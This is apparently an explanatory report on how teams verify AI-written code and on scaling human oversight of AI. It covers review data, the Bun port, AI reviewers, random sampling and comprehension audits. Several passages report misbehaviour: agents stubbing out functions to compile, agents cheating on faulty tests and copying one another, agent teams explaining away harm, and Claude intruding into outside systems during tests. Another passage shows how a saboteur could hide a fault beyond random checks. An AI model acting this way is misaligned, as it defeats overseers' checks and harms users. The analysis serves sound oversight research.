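| PRs with a fault | 10 | 31 |
| Share of faults that escape review | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Escaped faults | 8.1 | 27.7 |

Escaped faults rise about 3.4-fold, mostly because there is more code. Less thorough review adds only 11%, raising the number from about 25 to 27.7, because most PRs had no substantive review to begin with. If a substantive review caught 80% of faults, less thorough review would add 21%. It would add less if reviewers chose the riskiest changes to read closely. Total escaped faults would be higher if longer PRs contained more faults.

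An 11% increase would be very hard to detect from reverts. If a team had been reverting 0.8% of its PRs, as the .NET team did for changes not written by agents, the rate would rise to about 0.89%. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 160,000 PRs from each period, or 320,000 in total, and the study of the company covered 196,212. A team could therefore let through meaningfully more faults without a detectable rise in its reverts.

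Security faults are even harder to see this way, because the software can work normally until someone attacks it. A team that reads less code could go a long time without an incident and still be exposed to a serious one.

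## Can tests and other AI systems take over the checking?

Tests can take over most of the checking when someone has already defined correct behaviour precisely, for example when engineers translate a working program into another programming language. For a new feature, a person still has to decide whether the tests check for the right behaviour. AI reviewers find some faults that people miss, but they raise many false alarms and may miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code.

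| Substitute | What it checks | What it leaves to people | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Behaviour in the cases the tests cover | Other cases, and whether the tests are right | Writing and maintaining the tests |
| Formal proof | Whether the code meets a precise specification in every case | Whether the specification is right and complete | Writing the specification and finding the proof |
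| Triage | Which changes will probably take the most effort to review | Judging the changes | Serious faults in changes it ranks low |
| Automated review | Signs of faults in a change | Sorting real problems from false alarms, and finding what it missed | Time spent on its comments |

### A million lines and an existing test suite

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. One engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is again a company's account of its own product.

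The final change added about 1,009,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, to read it. To finish within the 11 days, reading 12 hours a day, that person would have had to cover about 7,600 lines an hour. That is more than seven times the speed at which Smart Bear doubted that reviewers were looking at the code.

Sumner relied mainly on tests instead. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and check what Bun does when it runs a program, so the same tests worked on the Zig and Rust versions. On one operating system, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the change once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really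 running. The agents had not skipped or deleted any. Willison (2026) says the language-independent test suite was crucial in making the port possible.

A person still did some of the checking. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then monitored the agents' output and compared many passages of old and new code. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions rather than the code. For example, while trying to get the code to compile, the agents began replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner instructed the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

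The port introduced 19 known regressions (faults that the old version didn't have). Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated Bun's records sat inside an assertion. Zig always runs such a line, but the Rust version left it out of release builds, so the fault appeared only in the software that users received.

Nineteen regressions is about one for every 53,000 lines added. That is very few, but the total includes only faults people found within eight weeks of the merge, when the new version was available mainly as a preview. Anthropic had been using it in Claude Code since June, though.

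The models' work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. Neither figure includes the work of writing the tests, which the team did over about five years of ordinary development.

A new feature has no earlier version to compare with. Suppose an agent adds refunds to an online shop and assumes that a refund includes the delivery charge. If the agent also writes the tests, they will contain the same assumption and pass even if it is wrong. Someone who knows the shop's policy has to read the tests or try the feature. Reading only the tests may not save much time, because they can be longer than the rest of the change. They were longer overall in the .NET project's agent PRs.

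Some automated tests don't need anyone to define the right answer. In fuzzing, a machine feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes, which are faults in any program. Since the port, Bun's team has used fuzzing to run its parsers, which interpret text such as code and settings, 100 billion times. This led to about 15 PRs, which Claude wrote and people reviewed. But fuzzing would miss a fault that makes a program refund the wrong amount, because the program wouldn't crash.

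### Checking a specification instead of the code

A test covers only the cases someone included, whereas a formal proof can cover every case. A person writes a specification, which states in mathematical terms what the program must do. An engineer or an AI system then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and software called a proof checker verifies each step. Nobody has to read the code or the proof to know that the code meets the specification, but a person must still judge whether the specification is right.

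Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers. A first specification might require each number in the output to be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, so the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. With both conditions, no program that returns a wrong answer can pass, regardless of the program's length.

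Checking a short specification instead of the code can save a lot of time. At 200 lines an hour, reading 5,000 lines of code takes 25 hours. If a 50-line specification describes everything that matters about that code, and each of its lines takes ten times as long to judge as a line of code, checking the specification takes two and a half hours.

Few features are that easy to specify. A full specification of the shop's refunds would have to cover discounts, taxes, partial refunds and late returns, and could be almost as long as the program. A proof also doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out, such as how fast the program runs or whether a screen is confusing, and it depends on assumptions about the hardware and other software. Proof is therefore most useful where correct behaviour can be stated briefly and mistakes are serious, as in encryption.

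Programmers already use a limited form of proof when they compile code. Many of Bun's old faults involved using memory that the program had already released. The Rust compiler rejects ordinary code with this kind of fault, but it can't rule it out in blocks that programmers mark as unsafe. Those blocks contain about 27,000 of the new version's 780,000 lines. Someone looking for such faults can concentrate on those blocks and the code they depend on.

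### Predicting which changes will take the most effort

Triage can help people decide what to read first, but it doesn't replace reading. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 33,707 agent PRs from 2,807 public projects. The model uses information available when a PR opens, such as the number of lines and files changed, the file types, the length of the description and whether it includes a plan.

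The model predicts whether a PR will be among the 20% that receive the most reviews and comments. The fifth of PRs that it ranks highest includes 69% of these high-effort PRs. In a project with 1,000 PRs, the model's top 200 would include 138 of the 200 high-effort PRs, compared with about 40 in a random selection of the same size.

The model was also tested on pairs of PRs picked at random, one high-effort and one not. It ranked the high-effort PR higher about 96% of the time on later PRs and 83% of the time on projects it had not seen in training. Ranking by size alone was right 93% of the time on later PRs but only 65% of the time on unseen projects. A model that read the PRs' text did hardly better than chance on unseen projects, so agents' descriptions seem to be of little use in predicting how much work their changes will cause.

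A change that takes little effort to review can still contain a serious fault. A 30-line change to a login system that reviewers approve without comment counts as low effort even if it lets attackers in. In these data, 28.3% of PRs merged almost immediately, so many low-effort cases may be changes that hardly anyone examined after the PR opened. The model was trained to predict review effort, not faults, so a team that used its ranking to decide which changes need no review could let serious faults through.

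The ranking is better suited to planning reviewers' time or asking for improvements before review begins. Dao and colleagues suggest flagging PRs that add more than 500 lines and quickly rejecting complex ones that lack a plan. They found that the model misses some small, safe-looking PRs that stall because the agent can't respond to a reviewer's more subjective requests.

### What automated reviewers catch and miss

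Anthropic ran its AI reviewer on past changes to its own code and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. These bugs had escaped the company's existing checks, which suggests that automated review can catch some bugs they miss.

This is Anthropic's estimate about its own product, and the tool would still have missed two thirds of the bugs. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms it would have raised. Catching a bug also requires a person or another agent to act on the tool's comment, which is less certain when the comment is one of many and nobody knows an incident will follow.

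False alarms account for much of the work that AI reviewers create for people. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, in 239 public projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of 31,073 comments and rejected 56.3%, while the other 7.3% started a discussion. They rejected 35.8% of the comments about how the code functioned for being false, redundant or irrelevant to the change. Comments about style and maintainability more often conflicted with the project's practices.

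At that acceptance rate, developers read about 2.7 comments for each one they accept. If each takes three minutes to check, they spend about eight minutes per accepted comment. That time is well spent when the comment prevents a serious fault, but not when it only changes a variable's name.

The study covers only comments that developers answered, about 9% of those CodeRabbit made on particular lines of code. Developers may have ignored the other comments, or fixed the problems without replying. The data end in September 2025, and the acceptance rate had risen since the tool's release two years earlier. Lin and colleagues had moderate success training small models to predict which comments developers would reject, so a filter could remove some false alarms before anyone reads them.

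Automated review may speed up decisions without making reviews better. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million PRs in 207 public projects that had moved from human review to review with language models and then with agents. Reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents were significantly faster than human-only reviews in projects that had adopted AI gradually or moved quickly to agents. But no combination of people and AI consistently beat human-only review on both speed and quality, and most combinations carried a higher risk of poor quality.

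Both measures have weaknesses. The researchers measured speed as days per thousand lines changed, which can make reviews of large changes look fast. A 1,000-line change that takes two days scores two days per thousand lines, while a 100-line change that takes one day scores ten. Agents more often took part in reviews of larger changes, so some of the apparent gain in speed may come from the size of the changes.

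The study's quality measure counts warning signs in the review process, such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines, but not faults in the code. One warning sign is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's PRs, so an AI tool that reviews every change always triggers it, even if its reviews are excellent. The study therefore gives little reason to expect better reviews from AI, but it doesn't show that more faults get past review.

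Changes that only AI has reviewed are less likely to merge. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of the 281 agent PRs that only review agents had commented on, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The review agents may not have caused this difference, since maintainers may not bother to review a PR they don't want. Of 98 AI-reviewed PRs closed without merging, 60.2% had received mostly comments that raised no important problem. The researchers identified important problems partly by keyword search, so they may have missed some useful comments.

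These studies examine automated review used alongside or instead of human comments, but they don't measure how much human reading it can safely replace. Some companies, including the one that doubled its output, already use it in place of human reading.

### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake

A second reviewer helps most when it catches faults that the first one misses. If the writer and the reviewers are copies of one model, they may all be wrong about a programming language or a project in the same way. Their errors are then correlated, so a fault that one of them misses is more likely to escape the others too.

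Suppose an AI reviewer misses half of all faults. If reviewers' misses are independent, two reviewers together miss a quarter of the faults and three miss an eighth. Now suppose half the faults come from misunderstandings the reviewers share with the coding agent. Each reviewer misses 90% of these but only 10% of the rest, so a single reviewer still misses half of all faults.

| AI reviewers | Faults missed if errors are independent | Faults missed if errors are correlated |
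|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 13% | 37% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |

Adding copies of the same reviewer soon stops helping much. A different kind of reviewer, such as a person who knows the project, could help more. If that person misses half of each kind of fault, one AI reviewer and the person together miss 25% of faults, which is fewer than five copies of the AI reviewer would miss.

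In the Bun port, Sumner reduced one source of correlation between the writer's and reviewers' errors. Two copies of Claude reviewed every change. Each was told to assume the code was wrong and saw only the diff, so the writer's reasoning couldn't influence it. They caught faults that had compiled and looked plausible, but they were still copies of one model. The reviewers and the tests both missed the 19 regressions, most of which involved differences between two languages that look alike. Shared blind spots could explain this, although independent reviewers can also miss the same subtle fault.

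AI products now often review code that they also wrote. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 agent pull requests (PRs) with at least one AI review, 8.8% of the agent PRs they could identify. The same product wrote and reviewed the change in 208,145 of these, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some PRs receiving both kinds of review. Copilot accounted for most of the same-product reviews.

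As a reviewer, Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on Copilot PRs and 1.49 on PRs from other products, though the changes may have differed in size or difficulty. Reviewers don't comment on faults they miss, so comment counts can't show whether a reviewer and a coding agent miss the same ones. Choosing a reviewer from another company may not prevent these shared misses, since two products can run on the same model.

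Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could not measure correlated errors, because public records rarely show which model a product used or which faults a change contained. They propose planting known faults in realistic PRs, then comparing AI reviewers that use the same model as the coding agent with reviewers that use a different one. Until someone runs this test on current agents, a team can't assume that five AI approvals are much better than one.

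### Agents that learn to cheat from one another

Agents in a team can also influence one another while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which its instructions forbade.

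When working alone, 7% of agents running on one OpenAI model cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Just telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests raised cheating from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

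Adding an AI reviewer did not solve the problem. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though nearly every cheat was labeled as rejected. So even when a reviewer catches almost every cheat, more cheating can follow if other agents can read the rejected work. Teams may need to keep rejected cheats out of the records that agents share, though Vaid did not test this in a working company.

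Warnings from honest agents helped more. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message explaining the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. Warnings helped much less once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after one warning.

Cheating spread among all the OpenAI models tested and two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. No honest solution could pass every test, which made cheating unusually tempting, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. The experiments show that cheating can spread under these conditions, but they don't measure how often it spreads in ordinary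 projects.

### When every agent checks only its own part

A team of honest agents can also check less than one agent working alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

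The teams' software caught fewer sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about 16 or 17 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test data. It was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So a model's behaviour alone, or in a team on one task, didn't reliably predict how a team would behave on another task.

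Much of the gap on the sepsis task seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or pass it to another agent. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing and in noticing and fixing harm accounted for 84% of the gap. These differences explained the gap on the news task less clearly.

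Agents' reviews of one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, and one agent was responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file. All the models were Anthropic's, so the results may differ for others.

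A person who supervises a team of agents could make the same mistake by approving eight PRs without running the combined program. Checking the combined program may find more serious problems than rereading each part, and on some projects it will take less time.

### Working practices that reviewers find helpful

Reviewers report that the most helpful practices move work back to code authors. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, then asked a much larger group there which practices had helped.

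| Practice | Had used it or seen it used | Chose it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the purpose of a change and the decisions behind it | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready, for example by passing the build, before review | 41% | 15% |
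| The team blocks changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |

The last column partly reflects how common each practice is, and none of these figures measures time saved or faults caught. Self-review also moves part of the verification tax to the author instead of removing it. It can still save time overall, because an author who corrects a mistake before submission spares a colleague from finding it, explaining it and checking the correction. One manager interviewed asks everyone to run the team's AI reviewer before opening a PR, then checks whether they did.

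Among respondents, 78% said AI had raised the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet those who used AI had, if anything, slightly more difficulty keeping up with PRs, perhaps because people with more to review are more likely to use it. Some 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI.

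Reviewers are also changing what they look for. In the survey, 71% said they now focus more on questions such as whether the design makes sense, and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a change solves the right problem. Tests and AI reviewers are least able to settle these questions, because the answers may depend on knowledge that nobody has written down.

A newer LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe suggests that many organisations combine human checking with agents that check their own work. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells a separate AI reviewer, so it benefits if companies worry about agents reviewing their own work.

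In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes tests. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, recommends sending changes that affect payments, access rights or databases to an engineer who owns that area, and says the company ships most of its own low-risk changes without human review. An organisation that follows this advice needs to know whether the changes it treats as low-risk really are, but only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks the defects that reach users.

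## What does this imply for overseeing more capable AI?

The evidence from software suggests that people will run out of time to read AI systems' work before it becomes too hard to understand. Checking a random sample can show whether ordinary work is sound, and the sample needn't grow with the amount of work. But a small sample will probably miss a single harmful act that an AI system has hidden.

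### Too hard to judge or too much to read

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and two common definitions stress different parts of it. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as using limited human oversight effectively when training AI models. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task".

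People can fail at oversight because they lack time or ability. An engineer could understand any one of 100,000 routine code changes, but a small team could not read them all. A ten-page proof that uses new mathematics takes little time to read, but the team may be unable to tell whether it is right.

Smaller changes, extra reviewers and random checks help when there is too much to read, but not when reviewers can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. To address the second problem, researchers have mostly studied ways for AI systems to help people judge difficult work. Bodkin and colleagues say these methods have made progress in limited settings, but they found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. They also know of no research on how people can oversee very large volumes of AI output.

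### Whether volume defeats oversight first

Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI will produce more output than people can oversee long before it produces output that experts can't understand. Suppose a team reads 80% of its code, and its output then grows eightfold, as Anthropic reported for the code its typical engineer merged. If the team spends the same hours reading at the same speed, it will read only 10% of the code, even though each change is as easy to understand as before.

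Anthropic met this problem when it looked for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It used AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts, and the agents missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

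Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Reading just the flagged transcripts, at one minute each, would have taken a person about 77 working years. The fourth incident had gone unnoticed because it was not in the first 141,000 transcripts, so reading those more carefully would not have revealed it.

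Software is a useful test of the argument because it is unusually easy to check. Tests can run in minutes, a diff records every edit, and a team can usually undo a bad change. Even so, at the company that doubled its output per developer, almost a third of changes got no human review. In fields without these aids, people might fall behind at a much lower volume of work.

But people kept reviewing at most of the firms Chen and Stratton studied, where output grew less. High volume makes full review expensive, and managers then decide whether to pay for it. AI may also produce an unusual amount of output in software, partly because agents can test their own code and keep working without help. In another field, a company might ask an AI system for only one ten-year research plan. Its managers could read the whole plan in an afternoon and still have no way to tell whether it was good. For work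 like that, the first obstacle is likely to be the difficulty of judging the output rather than the amount of it.

The sheer number of changes can also make work hard to check. An engineer who could understand any one of a thousand changes may not know how they work together, especially after reading only a few of them. In Anthropic's account of its own use of Claude, one employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

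### The case for needing less oversight

More capable AI may also make oversight easier. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, examine this question for AI research and development (R&D), where AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. They define the oversight gap as

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Better models could narrow the gap by making fewer mistakes, so that people need to check less, and by taking over routine work, so that people have more time for checking. AI systems also leave detailed logs and can be monitored continuously, which few human employees would accept. Chan and colleagues compare this with the move from assembly, which spells out a processor's individual instructions, to modern programming languages. Programmers now build much more complex software without reading the machine's instructions,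 and it still mostly does what they intended.

The comparison with compilers is encouraging but incomplete. A compiler translates code by fixed rules from a language with a precise meaning, whereas an agent has to guess what instructions in ordinary language leave out. Compiler bugs are also rare, so programmers have good reason not to check every translation.

Anthropic's figures do show agents needing less correction. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged success, partly by whether the user had to make corrections, so the measure would miss faults that neither that copy nor the user noticed.

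At face value, the failure rate fell from 74% to 24%, about a third of what it was. The total number of failures would still have risen if people had given Claude more than about three times as many of these tasks. Whether people need to check less overall depends on whether the failure rate falls faster than the amount of work grows.

The remaining errors may also matter more. Chan and colleagues point out that if AI speeds up AI research, a single decision, such as whether to train the next model, could lead to a much larger jump in capability than it does today. People might also become less able to check the work, because the results are harder to understand or because they no longer have the detailed knowledge that comes from doing it themselves. AI reviewers can make up for some of this, but they may miss the same errors as the agents they check.

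It is unclear whether human review already limits AI research. In June 2026, Anthropic said that human code review had become a new bottleneck. In November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

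Both accounts could be true. Anthropic may have found faster ways to review code, its staff may be reading less of it, or review may slow engineers without slowing research much. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

### What random checks can catch

If a team can't read everything, it can inspect a random sample. Suppose it inspects a share f of all changes and always recognises a bad one. If there are k bad changes, the chance of catching at least one is

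1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of changes inspected | Chance of catching at least one of ten bad changes | Chance of catching a single bad change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 5% |
| 20% | 89% | 20% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 90% |

Real reviewers do worse, finding about half of the faults planted in the experiments. At that rate, inspecting 5% of changes gives a 22% chance of catching at least one bad change if there are ten, and a 2.5% chance if there is only one.

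Sampling works well for estimating how often ordinary faults occur. If a team inspects 100 random changes and finds faults in ten, it can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is between about 5% and 18%. That range is almost the same whether the agents made 2,000 changes or 200,000, so the team can keep measuring quality without more hours of inspection as output grows. But if only one change is bad, the chance that the sample includes it falls from 5% with 2,000 changes to 0.05% with 200,000.

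This difference matters because accidental and deliberate faults follow different patterns. An agent that misunderstands a rule will probably break it many times, whether or not anyone is likely to look. An AI system trying to cause harm might need only one fault, such as a hidden way past a security check, and it could put that fault where people rarely look and make it resemble routine work.

Reading all the riskiest code is a better defence against accidents than against sabotage. A team might inspect every change to its login system but none to its documentation tools, and an AI that knew this could hide a deliberate fault in the documentation tools. Adding random checks everywhere would leave no place completely safe for the AI, but the chance of catching any one act of sabotage would stay low.

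Sampling still offers some protection if the system acts repeatedly. If reviewers inspect 5% of changes, they would have a 40% chance of discovering at least one of ten acts of sabotage. That discovery could also matter more than finding an ordinary bug, because other copies of the same model may behave the same way, which would give the company reason to recheck all their work. By then, though, the system may have done harm that undoing a code change can't repair, such as letting someone copy data.

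The AI companies' own evidence gives little reason to think that current models are secretly working against their developers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is very unlikely to have escaped notice in its models. That claim has to rest on evidence other than random checks of the models' work, because a company would expect those checks to find nothing wrong whether or not there had been one hidden act.

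### Testing the checkers

A company can learn more about rare acts by staging them. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated AI research and its effects. In one, a company instructs an AI system to sabotage a copy of its research environment, for example by tampering with an experiment, and records how often its safeguards detect the sabotage.

Suppose the safeguards catch 45 of 50 staged sabotage attempts. The estimated detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 78%. The result also applies only to the kinds of sabotage the testers thought of. Chan and colleagues add that these tests don't show whether a model would attempt sabotage without being told to, and that a test environment may not resemble real work closely enough.

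For accidental faults, Chan and colleagues suggest tracing defects in AI-written code and experiments back to the amount of oversight each piece of work received. If lightly checked work had many more defects, the company would know that it was checking too little. But the comparison could make close checking look useless, because people tend to check risky work more closely. It would also miss any defects that nobody had found. Chan and colleagues consider this the hardest of their oversight measures for companies to carry out.

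An easier start would be for companies to record how researchers divide their time, how far AI is involved in important decisions, and which actions AI systems may take without human approval. Chan and colleagues suggest reading such measures together. For example, growing AI involvement in important decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI-written work were also rising. They also recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, since companies may not want to publish these figures.

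Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these measures comes with a level at which a company should stop. A chart can show that people are spending less time on oversight every month, and still no one is obliged to act on it.

### Asking people to explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. They note that Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its R&D work in August 2026. On Anthropic's scale, leading a task means completing most of it from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. That person could supervise and approve the work without understanding it.

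An audit would work like an oral exam. Independent auditors would choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, which might include hundreds of pull requests. After studying it, they would call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram. For up to about 90 minutes, the contributors would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They would be allowed to use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.

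The contributors need to thoroughly understand the design, the code and their process, and have a good general grasp of the findings. At least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important point. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can do that reliably.

The auditors would then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause all releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until the contributors showed that they understood it. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Contributors could appeal, and the company could not punish individuals for failing.

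A fairly small number of audits could reveal a widespread loss of understanding. If contributors would fail an audit on a quarter of their contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, it takes 90 audits for the same chance. As with other random checks, the main advantage is that these numbers don't depend on how much the company produces.

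Random audits can also miss rare failures. If people failed to understand only one contribution in a thousand, the company would need about 2,300 random audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure. At two audits a week, the rate in the proposed trial, that would take 22 years. Auditors could improve the odds by choosing contributions that show signs of little human attention. Bodkin and colleagues found one possible sign in public AI repositories, where reviewers now write far fewer comments per line of code.

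No company has tried the idea yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. Combined, that is roughly 52 hours per audit, which is a lot of time for one contribution but little compared with reading everything.

The trial would also be hard to interpret. If the auditors found no gaps in understanding, either the staff understood their work or the audits were poor at detecting gaps, and the researchers acknowledge that the trial could not show which. Passing an audit also wouldn't prove that the code is safe, because someone can explain a system well and still miss a fault, especially one that an AI system has deliberately hidden.

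### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviewers also face a version of the verification tax, because they have to judge a company's claims from the evidence it shows them. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about risk and mostly agrees with the company's conclusions, but it has repeatedly found the supporting evidence weak.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that argued the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the report. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarizing it.

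The August *Risk Report* covers models up to July 2026. One of its topics is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model might misuse its access to a company's systems. Code review is directly relevant because Anthropic lists pull request reviews among the measures that can block a harmful action. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

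Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

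That reasoning offers little reassurance about future models. If the risk is low because current models can't do much harm, it will rise as models improve unless the safeguards improve too.

The October review was itself limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither.

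METR had much more access for its November review of the same report's claims about automated research, including to a large amount of unpublished data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Greater access can therefore lead a reviewer to a different view of how close a company is to its own limits. The public can't check that view, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

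### The incentive to skip checks

A company that can check its AI systems' work may still decide not to. Chan and colleagues distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight that people carry out, because a company may save money by doing less than it could. If AI frees up researchers' time, the company can also spend that time building more capable models, which then need more oversight.

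Some economic work, such as *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treats checking as the scarce input when AI makes other work cheap. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi model a conflict between workers and their employers that can also arise between a company and everyone else.

Suppose a month of extra checks before a release would cost a company $100 million in delayed sales but have a 1% chance of preventing an accident that would cost the world $50 billion.

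| | Whole loss counted | Company's share counted (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected loss prevented by the checks | $500 million | $50 million |
| Cost of the checks | $100 million | $100 million |
| Are the checks worthwhile? | Yes | No |

The company would skip the checks even if it estimated every number correctly. The problem is worst for the largest accidents, because a company can't pay more than it has. Any damage beyond that falls on other people and doesn't affect the company's decision.

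Competition adds to the pressure, since a company that stops to check may lose customers to one that doesn't. Bodkin and colleagues warn that this pressure could gradually weaken comprehension audits, and they think the strongest protection is outside rules that bind all the competing companies. They also see some pressure in favor of audits, because a company's leaders have their own reasons to want staff who understand its systems, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Neither promise includes testing whether staff understand the work.

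Auditors have incentives too. Few organisations have the expertise to audit a leading AI company, and those that do often depend on the company for access or income. Bodkin and colleagues suggest mandatory audits in which the company can't choose its auditor.

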